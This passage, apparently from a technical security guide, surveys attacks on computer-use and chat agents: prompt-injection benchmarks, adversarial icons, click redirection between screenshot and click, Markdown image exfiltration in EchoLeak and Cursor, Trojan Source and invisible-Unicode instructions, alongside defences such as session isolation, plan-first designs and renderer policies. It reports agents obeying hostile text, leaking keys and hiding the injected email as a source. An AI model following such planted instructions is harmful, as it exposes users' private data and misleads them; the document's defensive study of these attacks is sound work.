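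Cao and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's training against injections and a defence in its harness helped protect the computer-use agents. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the only model tested as both a computer-use agent and a browser-use agent, make this less clear. It did far worse as a browser-use agent on three services, which its training can't explain because the model was the same, but it did better as one on Messenger. The test cases differed as well as the harnesses, and Messenger had only ten browser-use cases, so the benchmark cannot show which kind of agent is safer.

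The user's request strongly affected how often the agent attempted the attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in 97% of cases when replying to emails, but in 17% when only summarising them. An instruction to send information looks more natural during a task that already involves sending messages. Adding a warning about prompt injection to the system prompt did not consistently help, and attacks became more successful in some combinations of model and service.

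### Harmless icons that attract clicks

A picture can misdirect an agent without giving it any instruction. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added ordinary icons to 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. They tested 19 models from eight families. Each model had to find a particular control, and an attack succeeded if the model clicked somewhere else.

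The researchers did not allow an icon to cover the correct control or look too much like it. A second model proposed up to three icons at a time and where to put them. The researchers tested the altered screenshots on the target model, kept the most promising one and added more icons in the next round. Against the models that were hardest to mislead, this search succeeded 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as placing icons at random.

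After the first successful attack on a screenshot, the target model clicked an added icon in more than 15% of further trials, compared with less than 1% for random icons, so the added icons did more than clutter the screen. Icons that the researchers developed against two different models also worked almost equally well on other models, so an attacker might be able to develop icons on one model and use them against another.

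A filter that looks for hostile instructions would find none here, because each icon is harmless in itself. But the search needed repeated access to a model, the exact screenshot and the position of the correct control. Someone who controls one advert on a changing page would rarely have all three. The experiment also used icons pasted onto still images, so it measured wrong clicks and not the damage they might cause.

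### Harm during ordinary tasks

An agent can cause harm by doing what the user asked without noticing a danger on the screen. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tests this with 300 tasks across 12 categories, and each task begins with a harmless request. In 159 tasks the danger is already in the environment, such as a fake login page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141 the agent causes the harm as it works, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

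An attack counted as successful only if it led to a harmful result, such as the agent entering the user's details on a fake login page. Just opening the page did not count. For pop-ups, clicking the option that trusted the message counted as harm. Open-source models that worked alone caused harm in more than 90% of tasks on average, compared with 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and nearly half for Claude 4.5 Opus.

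As in Pirch and colleagues' tests, a task counted if at least one of its three runs was harmful. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rate per run could therefore be from about 24% to 73%. VPI-Bench averages its three runs, so its scores are not directly comparable.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse, with its rate rising to 92.7%, when one model divided the task and another carried out the pieces. A model that receives only "fill in this form" may lack the context that makes the form suspicious, and in a separate test Claude 4.5 Sonnet could not reconstruct the user's purpose from the list of smaller tasks. Models that refused usually did so in the first few steps. Those that continued rarely reconsidered, although the screen often showed better evidence of danger later.

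### What the success rates leave out

All of these scores are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models in VPI-Bench and had replaced Claude 4.5 by mid-2026. Developers sometimes publish newer results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Those results are useful only if the developer also reports how many attempts the attacker had and whether the test covered the model alone or the whole product.

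Cao and colleagues wrote their hostile pages before the test and did not revise them after a failure. A real attacker can try again with different wording, so a low score on fixed attacks may understate the risk. An agent can also get a low score because it is too weak to finish the attacker's task. UI-TARS, a small model for operating graphical interfaces, attempted that task in 79% of the Amazon cases and completed none of them, but a more capable model that attempted it as often would have been dangerous.

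The scores can also overstate how risky a well-protected product is. No person approved the agents' actions in these tests, and some of the harm depended on uploading a file or running a command. Egress control might have blocked the upload, and a sandbox might have kept the file out of reach. Neither would stop an agent whose job includes sending email from sending a damaging message through the user's account.

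### The gap between check and use

Even if the model reads the screenshot perfectly, the screen can change before the click. This is the same kind of timing flaw that affects path checks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it by what an action refers to. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the button or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The agent has a problem when

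Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>check</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>use</sub>).

A change on the screen can misdirect an agent's click even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues found that an advert on the Forbes home page could load late and cover the place where an agent was about to click, so the click opened the advert. A person would usually notice the advert and wait, but the agent receives no new screenshot while the model is choosing its action.

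Xu measured the time from screenshot to click in ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The individual times in the illustrative timeline below are assumptions, but their total is close to Xu's average.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The harness captures the screen, with "Run tests" at (600, 450) |
| 0.1 s | The harness shrinks the image and sends it to the model |
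| 2.0 s | A dialog opens, with "Allow" at (600, 450) |
| 6.3 s | The model returns the position of "Run tests" |
| 6.4 s | The harness converts the coordinates |
| 6.5 s | The click presses "Allow" |

The model made no mistake in this example, so training it to recognise hostile text would not have helped.

#### Clicking a position or naming an element

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change:

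- **Layout:** a pop-up or late advert moves or covers a control.
- **Data:** a price, stock level or bid changes while the button stays in place.
- **Expiry:** a one-time code or other time-limited step becomes invalid.

When the layout changed, agents that clicked coordinates failed, but agents that named a page element often still worked because the browser found the element in its new position. If the element had disappeared, these agents usually failed to act instead of clicking something else. Midscene read the page's structure but still clicked coordinates, and it failed too, so for this kind of change, how an agent acts matters more than how it reads the page.

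Naming the element does not help if the effect of pressing it changes. In one case, the user told the agent to buy a ticket only if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent checked the price, but $700 when it pressed the correct button and bought the ticket.

#### Deliberate changes

In Xu's tests, a hostile program changed the screen one second after the screenshot. A small banner in the corner never redirected a click from Claude Opus 4.6, and a warning dialog in the centre usually made the agent stop. A full-screen window received 30 of 45 clicks. A window exactly over the intended button received all 45, as did an invisible layer on a web page.

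The attack that placed a window over the button depended on predicting where the model would click. A window in the same place received 58% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because both models aimed lower. Xu expects an attacker who studied each model's aim to do better, so the zero for Qwen3.6-plus is weak evidence that it is safer.

The attacker in these tests already runs a program in the user's desktop session. Unless the desktop isolates programs from each other, such a program could often read the user's files or send its own clicks, so the attacker may gain little by redirecting the agent. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the attacker controls only a web page that the agent visits, which is a more relevant threat for a developer who lets an agent browse strangers' sites.

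#### Looking again before the click

A harness can take another screenshot just before it sends the click. Xu's version compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target, then the rest of the screen, then the list of windows. If any comparison finds a suspicious change, the harness cancels the click. With Claude Opus 4.6, the check blocked all 180 attacks that used visible windows and added less than a tenth of a second. It almost never detected the invisible web layer, because both screenshots looked the same.

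Jiang and colleagues put the monitor inside the browser. It records changes to the page's elements and their sizes while the model computes its next action, and cancels the action if it finds any. This monitor can detect a new price and some changes that don't appear in a screenshot. It cannot detect another program's window on top of the browser, so a desktop agent needs both checks.

Both methods may interrupt ordinary work. Xu recorded no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but the harness cancels a click when more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about the area of a square 64 pixels wide, and a video or chat notification could easily change more than that. Jiang and colleagues' monitor would also stop often on a page whose adverts keep changing. The harness could let the model look again and choose a new action, but this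 takes several more seconds, during which the page may change again.

Checking the screen again before clicking also leaves a short gap between the check and the click, about a tenth of a second in Jiang and colleagues' design. Browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it checks and clicks. Sending a request that includes the user's condition is safer, if the service accepts one. For example, if the order for the ticket states a maximum price of $600, the seller's server can check that limit at the moment of sale, regardless of the price the agent saw several seconds earlier.

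## What protects an agent that acts through a screen?

For most buttons, no server checks the user's conditions before the click takes effect. The damage from a misdirected click therefore depends on which windows the agent can see and control. The operating system sets those limits, which vary widely between desktops.

### What one program can do to another's windows

By default, X11, the older display system for Linux and similar systems, lets any program connected to the display read other windows, record the user's keystrokes, and send artificial clicks and typing. An extension can restrict untrusted programs, but few desktops use it. A harness can therefore control an X11 desktop without asking the user. A hostile test from the stranger's repository can do the same unless its sandbox blocks the connection to the display.

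Wayland, which has replaced X11 on most Linux desktops, shows each program only its own windows and sends keystrokes only to the program in use. To capture the screen or control other windows, a program normally has to go through a desktop service that shows the user a consent dialog. Some Wayland desktops also let programs capture the screen without a dialog. Older X11 programs run through a compatibility layer, where they can usually still read each other's windows and keystrokes.

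Windows gives each process an integrity level, and a process cannot send input to a window whose process has a higher level. This stops an ordinary program from clicking buttons in a tool running as administrator. But most of a user's programs run at the same medium level, so the rule does not stop a mail program from sending input to a code editor. It also does not prevent screenshots.

macOS requires the user's permission before a program can record the screen, and a separate permission before it can use the accessibility functions to press buttons in other programs. Neither permission is limited to the application that the task needs. macOS also often assigns a command-line program's permissions to the terminal emulator that started it. A developer who approves screen control for one agent may therefore give it to every command in that terminal.

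### Why screen control undoes other limits

Suppose the harness runs the agent's shell commands in a sandbox that blocks access to the developer's SSH key, but the agent can also click and type on the developer's desktop. The agent can open the developer's terminal and type the blocked command there, and the command succeeds because that terminal runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also reach the developer's email and cloud accounts through a browser that is already logged in.

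None of these programs has a flaw, because the agent's input reaches them as if it came from the developer. A consent dialog doesn't help much, because it only determines whether the agent may control the screen. Once it has permission, the agent can click on anything.

Moving the agent elsewhere restores some of the lost separation:

| Arrangement | What it separates | What can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
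| Separate user account | Private files, saved passwords, browser logins | The desktop, if both accounts' programs draw on it |
| Separate account and desktop session | Also windows, clipboard, mouse and keyboard | The kernel, installed programs, shared folders |
| Virtual machine | Also the kernel and installed programs | Any folder, clipboard or login that the user shares |

The agent then starts without the developer's logins and open documents, which often make it useful. If the developer logs the agent into an email account, hostile text in a message can lead it to misuse that account under any of the three arrangements.

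### Microsoft's agent workspace

Microsoft has built the second arrangement into Windows as a feature called agent workspace. It added the feature to test versions of Windows in late 2025, along with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in ordinary programs. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent has its own account and works in a separate session while the user keeps working in theirs. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

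The workspace keeps the agent out of most of the user's profile, including the folder where SSH keys normally are. However, Windows can give it read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Since December 2025, test versions have asked the user first, and the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice covers all six folders, so a developer who keeps projects in Documents has to share all six to let the agent edit one project. The agent can also use any program installed for all users.

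Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) claims that the workspace rests on "recognized security boundaries" that the company will defend under its usual rules for fixing flaws. The commitment is useful because other vendors have closed reports of sandbox escapes without a fix. But it covers the separation between accounts and sessions and does not extend to the agent's decisions. Microsoft warns that prompt injection can lead to data theft or malware installation.

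In June 2026, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that lets developers choose a type of isolation and list the files and network destinations an agent may use. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that MXC's session isolation mitigates fake interface elements, injected input and data leaks between sessions. That is plausible for attacks from another session, but a web page open in the agent's own session can still show it a fake dialog.

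The first preview supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that the stable version followed on 7 October 2026 and describes the session type as the one for agents that need a graphical interface. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that these sessions have their own account, desktop and clipboard. MXC can help developers find missing permissions by recording which actions its rules would block. It can't do this for sessions, so developers of screen-based agents have to find those permissions by trial and error.

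Most of the evidence for these protections is Microsoft's own description. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* recorded in August 2026 that the project's README warned during the preview that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and called the default rules "overly permissive". This is consistent with the earlier claim about agent workspace, because Windows can reliably separate two accounts even if a loose profile gives one of them too much access. The warning predates the stable version, so anyone relying on MXC against attackers should check whether the current documentation still contains it.

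Microsoft also offers a lighter and a heavier arrangement. In the lighter one, described in *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent stays in the user's session and only its tool calls and code run in containers. That suits a coding agent, but an agent that clicks could still reach the user's other windows. The heavier one, Windows 365 for Agents, runs the agent on a computer in the cloud. Microsoft says that the effects of a compromise stay inside a disposable machine. That holds for damage to the machine, but not for emails the agent has already sent from a company account.

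### Fixing the plan before looking at the screen

A separate session limits what a deceived agent can reach, but hostile text can still change what the agent tries to do. Many defences try to recognise such text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, consider these defences fragile. One learns from examples and misses new attacks, and another uses a model as an auditor, which hostile text can also mislead.

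Their own design keeps the model that makes decisions from seeing the screen at all. It adapts CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use text-based tools, and works in six steps:

1. A language model called the planner receives the user's request and a list of functions. It receives no screenshot.
2. The planner writes a complete program for the task, with branches for the different things that the screen might show.
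3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
4. When the program needs information from the screen, a second model examines the screenshot or the page's structure. It returns a short description or the position of a button.
5. A further model call compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible".
6. The interpreter follows the branch for that result and carries out the clicks or typing written there.

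Suppose the user asks for a test run and the README on the screen contains an instruction to upload the SSH key. The second model may repeat the instruction in its description. But the planner never receives that description, and the program contains no upload step for the interpreter to run. Foerster and colleagues call this property control flow integrity, meaning that the attacker cannot add actions to the plan or change the conditions that connect them.

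The attacker can still influence the values that the program uses. If the plan copies an install command from a web page into a terminal, whoever wrote the page chooses what the agent types. The original CaMeL tracks where each value came from and applies rules before a tool uses it. Foerster and colleagues left out these rules because they only work for actions with a fixed meaning, which a click doesn't have.

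The planner also has to foresee everything that might happen. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for a benchmark of text-based tools. Roughly half of each plan never ran. The researchers added common routines, such as closing cookie banners, to the planner's system prompt, along with advice to observe and verify before each action. With this guidance and the comparison step, the system solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 without them.

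Some tasks do not fit the design. The planner cannot "set up the project by following its README", because the steps are in a file it must not read. It could, however, handle "press Run tests and report the result".

#### How much performance remains

The researchers used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Scripts grade 339 of the tasks, and the other 30 count as successes by default. Three agents first attempted the tasks without isolation, taking at most 15 steps on each. The table shows how many script-graded tasks each agent solved alone, and how many of those were still solved when it supplied the perception model for the isolated design. The first column of numbers was calculated by removing the 30 default successes from each agent's overall score.

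| Agent | Solved without isolation | Isolated, one attempt | Isolated, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The paper's main claim, that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, refers to the last cell, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the share is 28%. A user can't let an agent try five times to send an email or buy a ticket. Foerster and colleagues suggest that software could choose the best of several plans before any of them runs, but they have not built it.

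The table understates the isolated system's performance by giving it no credit for tasks that only it could solve. On all 339 graded tasks, the version with UI-TARS solved 51 in one attempt and 77 within three, while UI-TARS alone solved 60. The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models depends on those three attempts. The 15-step limit probably favors the isolated system. It lowered Claude's score without isolation to 37.7%, whereas its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%, and the isolated system would probably keep a smaller share of that higher score.

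The planner mattered much more than the perception model, which interprets the screen. The three perception models scored within four percentage points of each other on the same 60 tasks. In a separate comparison of nine planners, GPT-5 did best, solving 12 of 17 tasks. Newer planners may therefore do better. The design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an agent without it. A variant that calls the planner again at every step, without showing it the screen's contents, used almost 30 times as many tokens, with similar results.

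#### Steering the agent down a legitimate branch

An attacker who can't add a branch may still influence which branch the interpreter takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They assume that the attacker controls part of a web page, such as an advert, and can roughly predict the plan. Predicting the plan is realistic for common routines, and the advice that made the planner more successful also made its plans more predictable.

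In the first attack, an advert looked like a cookie banner. The plan contained a routine for closing such banners, so the second model found the fake button and the interpreter clicked it, which opened the attacker's site. The planner had written every action the agent took. If a later step types a password into "the login form", the agent could then type it into a fake one.

The researchers tried two checks. The first compared the screenshot with the page's structure. It stopped simple image adverts, which Google's page code labels as advertisements, but failed against adverts whose own code replaced that label. The second used an independent model to confirm the result. It had difficulty distinguishing real cookie banners from fake ones without blocking harmless tasks, and it raised token use to about 6.6 times that of an undefended agent.

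The second attack changed the advert's pixels so that the perception model returned a false but plausible position. It got past the independent check even when the researchers set that check to reject many harmless pages. The attacker calculates the changes from the model's internals, and so normally needs a copy of the model. That makes the attack harder to use than the cookie banner, which relies only on appearance.

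Control flow integrity still narrows the attacker's options. With a fake cookie banner, an attacker has to exploit only one common routine. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would have to manipulate several observations in a plan written for that transfer, and that plan would have to contain the actions the attacker needs.

### How the protections compare

Simpler measures can stop some of the attacks that a fixed plan does not. The protections in the next table were not tested against the same attacks, so they can't be ranked on this evidence.

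| Protection | What it stops | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session or virtual machine | Clicks in the user's other windows | New logins, files to share | Established operating-system mechanisms; Microsoft's claims for its own products |
| Plan fixed in advance | Instructions on the screen that add actions | Most single attempts fail; about 1.9 times the tokens | OSWorld tests, and attacks that steered the plan |
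| Fresh screenshot before acting | Visible changes after the agent last looked | Under a tenth of a second, plus cancelled clicks | Blocked all 180 visible-window attacks in Xu's tests, but almost no invisible ones |
| Limits on applications and sites | Visits to unapproved sites, use of unneeded programs | Blocked tasks, lists to maintain | Enforced in existing sandboxes, but attackers have misused allowed sites |
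| Passwords and payments left to the user | Password theft, unapproved purchases | The user has to be available | Mostly indirect: agents entered details on fake login pages |

#### A fresh screenshot

A fresh screenshot and a fixed plan protect against different problems. The fake cookie banner is already on the page when the agent first looks, so a second screenshot shows the same banner and the click goes ahead. A fixed plan does not stop a button from moving between the moment the second model finds it and the click. To combine the two measures, the interpreter can check the area around the button just before each click and return to the observation step if that area has changed.

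#### Limits on applications and sites

A list of allowed sites, enforced by software outside the agent, could have blocked the visit to the attacker's site in the cookie-banner attack, unless the attacker could publish on an allowed site. Foerster and colleagues point out that rules on web requests suit browser agents but are hard to apply to a desktop, because a click in a local program may delete a file without sending a request.

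On a desktop, the agent's account should have only the programs the task needs. In agent workspace, the user has to arrange this by installing other programs for particular accounts instead of for everyone. A list of allowed programs protects little if it includes a terminal, since the agent can start almost anything from there.

If a service offers a narrow programming interface, the agent can call it instead of clicking. Chen and colleagues note that such calls are often easier to log than clicks, but that one call can have wider effects than one click. A call that only reads test results is safer than a browser session logged in as the developer, but a call with full control of the account may be riskier than that session.

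#### Passwords and payments

Microsoft says agents should have access to sensitive information such as card data only in situations the user has authorised. Keeping the password out of the agent's session achieves this without relying on the model. The agent stops at the login page, and the user types the password. The harness has to stop capturing the screen and keystrokes while the user types, or the password may end up in the model's input and the transcript.

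The user also has to check that the page is genuine, because the agent may have followed a link to a fake one. A password manager helps by filling in a password only on the site where the user saved it, but it should stay locked while the agent has control.

After the login, the agent can use the open account without knowing the password. The service should therefore also ask the user to confirm purchases on a device the agent cannot control, such as the user's phone. The bank can show the amount and the recipient there, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's screen. Confirming an occasional purchase is tolerable, but an agent that places dozens of small orders a day would be almost useless if the user had to confirm each one. A separate card with a low spending limit suits that job better, because the bank enforces the limit on every order.

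## What can go wrong when a chat window or editor renders a model's output?

Displaying an agent's answer can leak a user's private data, even if the user keeps passwords and payments away from the agent. Models usually write answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, which the chat window or editor renders as a formatted page. If the answer contains an image, the program requests it from a server, and that request can carry private data over the network.

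Suppose the stranger's README tells the model to end its answer with an image and to include a key from the project's settings in the image's address. If the model obeys, the leak takes three steps:

1. The model writes an image address that contains the key.
2. The renderer requests the image from that address.
3. The attacker's server records the request, including the key.

The image doesn't have to exist, because the request for it already carries the data. The model has made no tool call, so the harness has nothing to block or ask the user to approve. A network rule for shell commands doesn't help either if the chat window runs outside the sandbox.

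Like images, link previews and diagrams can leak data. Some programs fetch a linked page to show a preview, and some pass parts of the answer to a diagram engine that can load its own images. Without a preview, a link leaks data only if the user clicks it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his team at Aim Labs extracted private data from it by sending an employee one email (CVE-2025-32711). The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, only to ask Copilot an ordinary question later. The attack passed through seven components:

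| Component | Its job | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find material relevant to the question | Found the attacker's email, which covered many common office topics |
| Injection classifier | Block instructions aimed at the model | Missed instructions that seemed to address the human recipient |
| Model | Answer from the retrieved material | Put private data into an image address |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites | Missed a less common Markdown notation for links and images |
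| Browser | Display the answer | Requested the image automatically |
| Content security policy | Limit the servers that the page can load images from | Allowed the request, because it went to Microsoft Teams |
| Teams preview service | Fetch content from a given address | Forwarded the request, with the data, to the attacker's server |

The classifier and the link filter failed, and the model followed a stranger's instructions. The other four components behaved as designed. Retrieval is supposed to find email from outside the company, browsers load images, and a preview service fetches other people's pages. The data leaked because the policy treated Teams as a safe destination, although Teams would forward a request to any server.

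The email also told its "recipient" not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. The employee might have noticed a broken image, but not where it came from.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added ways to keep outside messages out of some answers. They worked only from public reports, so they could not confirm how the fix works.

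Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and NVD rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's classification, listed in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, is more informative than either score because it identifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise output before another component uses it. Printing raw escape sequences in a terminal is the same kind of mistake.

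Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI product. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Ravia's, Willison calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend: earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile page, or could take only certain data. Willison's description is more useful for prevention because he warns of any system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

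Removing images from the chat window blocks only one way to leak data. The ShadowLeak flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to their Gmail. A hostile email could make the agent visit a web address containing data from the inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring software might have shown no sign of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

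### Diagrams in a code editor

Cursor had a similar flaw. It could draw diagrams from Mermaid, a text notation that models often use to explain code, and these diagrams could include images from other servers. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes a source file with hostile instructions in a comment. When the user asked Cursor to explain the file, the agent searched the project for keys and drew a diagram whose image address contained one. A second demonstration stole the notes Cursor had saved about the user.

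Cursor received the report on 30 June 2025 and released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The fix was incomplete. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) records other ways to load an image through a diagram, which Cursor blocked in version 1.7.

The severity scores for the two flaws are hard to compare because they assume different levels of attacker privilege. The first flaw has a score of 4.4 in MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), based on an attacker who already has high privileges. The second has a score of 5.9, based on an attacker with none. This fits the demonstration better, since anyone who can get a file into the project can write a comment.

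### Trojan Source

A renderer can also mislead without contacting a server, by displaying text in a different order from the file. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes invisible direction marks for mixing languages such as Arabic and English. If a file contains "abc" between a mark that starts right-to-left text and the mark that ends it, the screen shows "cba".

In 2021, Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* applied these marks to program code. (This is Ross Anderson of Cambridge, not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force report.) Most compilers reject stray control characters in code but accept them in comments and quoted text, so an attacker can place the marks there to make part of a comment look like code, or code look like a comment. In one example, a function appears to subtract money from a bank account but ends before the subtraction. A reader can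 miss this because the word that ends the function looks like part of a comment.

The attack worked in all 12 programming languages tested. GitHub searched more than a billion saved changes for suspicious marks for the researchers and found 7,444. The researchers judged 98.8% of these to be false positives, many probably caused by carelessly written tools that insert the marks. The rest used techniques similar to the attack's, but not necessarily to attack anyone. Some, for example, were in code made deliberately hard to read.

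An agent's model receives characters in their stored order, as a compiler does, so it could detect a problem that a human reviewer can't see when checking the agent's changes or commands. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that direction marks can make someone approve a command that differs from the one on the screen.

### Instructions in invisible characters

Other characters let an attacker write a message to the model that the user can't see at all. There are three main kinds:

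- **Tag characters** are invisible copies of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that almost no font draws them, but that several leading models read them as normal text.
- **Zero-width characters** take up no space. Two of them can stand for 0 and 1, so a long enough series can spell out a sentence.
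- **Variation selectors** normally choose between two versions of a symbol. There are 256 of them, enough to represent every value of a byte, and an attacker can hide a series of them after an emoji.

Models can write invisible characters as well as read them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a researcher's 2024 report that Microsoft 365 Copilot could put private data into a link as invisible characters. The user saw a normal link and sent the data by clicking it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

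#### How often models obey

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gave five models trivia questions containing a hidden instruction to answer with a different word. Some runs also gave the model a tool for running Python code, and some used a system prompt explaining that the text contained a hidden message. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over all versions of the hidden message.

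| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model can write a short program to decode the message. These averages exaggerate the danger of a hostile README, because three-quarters of the versions came with a hint. Without a hint, models followed the message at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and up to 11% of the time with it. With both the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 always followed messages in tag characters. GPT-5.2 almost never read tag characters but followed about 70% of messages in zero-width characters.

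An attacker normally can't write to the system prompt, though Graves points out that a hostile tool description may serve the same purpose. A README's visible text could also explain the code, but he did not test this. The hidden instruction only changed a trivia answer, and developers have since released newer models, so current agents may behave differently when a hidden message asks for something harmful.

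#### What products filter

Products can remove tag characters before they reach the model. Cyber Security News reported that when the security company FireTail tested six assistants in September 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

FireTail's result for Claude seems to contradict Graves, who found that Claude models read tag characters well. This is probably because he used Anthropic's API, while FireTail tested the finished product. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that a few vendors now filter tag characters in their APIs too, but a developer who builds a harness on an API should first test whether it does.

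A filter for one kind of character may miss another. FireTail's *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that text hidden in emoji worked on Gemini on the first attempt and on Grok on the second, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. FireTail sells software that detects such text, and its published results do not include how often each attack worked.

### Protections for the renderer

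The simplest protection is never to load remote content automatically. The renderer can show an image's full address in plain text and let the user decide whether to load it. This stops the zero-click leak, but it also stops project status badges and charts from other sites from appearing automatically. Users can still be persuaded to click, so the program should warn them about long addresses that might contain data. Amazon went further and stopped displaying links in its assistant Q for Business.

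#### A strict content security policy

A content security policy is a web page's list of the servers it may contact, and the browser blocks requests to any others. It works even if the Markdown filter misses something. The policy should block everything by default and allow only the servers that the chat window needs.

Copilot's list of servers allowed to supply images was too broad. It had 29 entries, and 11 were wildcards that each covered a group of servers. Researchers at Aim found two services on the list that would forward a request. The first, in SharePoint, required the user to accept an invitation from the attacker, so they kept looking and found the second in Teams. Before adding a server to such a list, a developer should check whether it forwards or redirects requests, and whether strangers can publish there, as they can on Hugging Face.

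Reddy and Gujral recommend sending permitted images through a proxy that accepts only signed addresses with an expiry time. The model can't produce a valid signature, so the proxy rejects any address the model invents. This works only if the harness limits signing to addresses of images from its own sources. If it signs every address in the model's answer, the proxy will accept invented addresses too.

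They expect strict policies, domain lists and signed proxies to stop the zero-click leak, but they don't expect labels on outside text or a scanner for private data to stop it. These are predictions, as the paper states that they ran no experiments, although one passage mentions "our tests".

#### Filtering after parsing

The link filter failed because Markdown has several notations for the same link, and a renderer has to recognise all of them. It is therefore safest to remove links and images after the renderer has parsed the answer, when every notation for an image has become the same kind of element. The same check has to cover HTML inside the Markdown and anything a diagram engine produces. Cursor's second fix suggests that blocking known forms one at a time is unreliable. A diagram engine can instead run in a separate frame with no network access, which has little effect on most diagrams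 because they need no pictures.

Passages from a README or web page should appear as plain text in a marked box, with no active links or images. This makes tables harder to read, but the user can see which words came from an outside source.

### Protections against hidden text

Visible notation works for invisible Unicode characters as well as terminal control codes. GitHub displays a warning and the codes of direction marks. Visual Studio Code highlights them too, along with letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "H". These warnings clutter documents in Arabic or Hebrew, where many of the characters are harmless. For program code, Boucher and Anderson suggest a narrower rule that allows a direction mark if a matching mark ends its effect within the same comment or quoted text, so that it can't rearrange the code outside.

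The harness has to remove hidden characters before it sends the text to the model, because visible marks don't protect the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original with the cleaned text and recording what was removed. A harness that does this can also alert the user that a README contained a hidden message, which is good evidence of an attack.

It's hard to write a complete list of characters to remove. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that were invisible in all three. Variation selectors belong to a different category, so they are not even in that count. Removing everything invisible would damage ordinary text:

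| Characters | Ordinary use | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | Combined emoji, some Indian scripts | One emoji becomes several; some letters take the wrong shape |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Keeping letters apart, for example in Persian | Letters join and words look misspelt |
| Direction marks | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English | Numbers and punctuation appear in the wrong place |
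| Variation selectors | Choosing a version of a symbol | The symbol may change its appearance |
| Tag characters | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales | A plain black flag remains |

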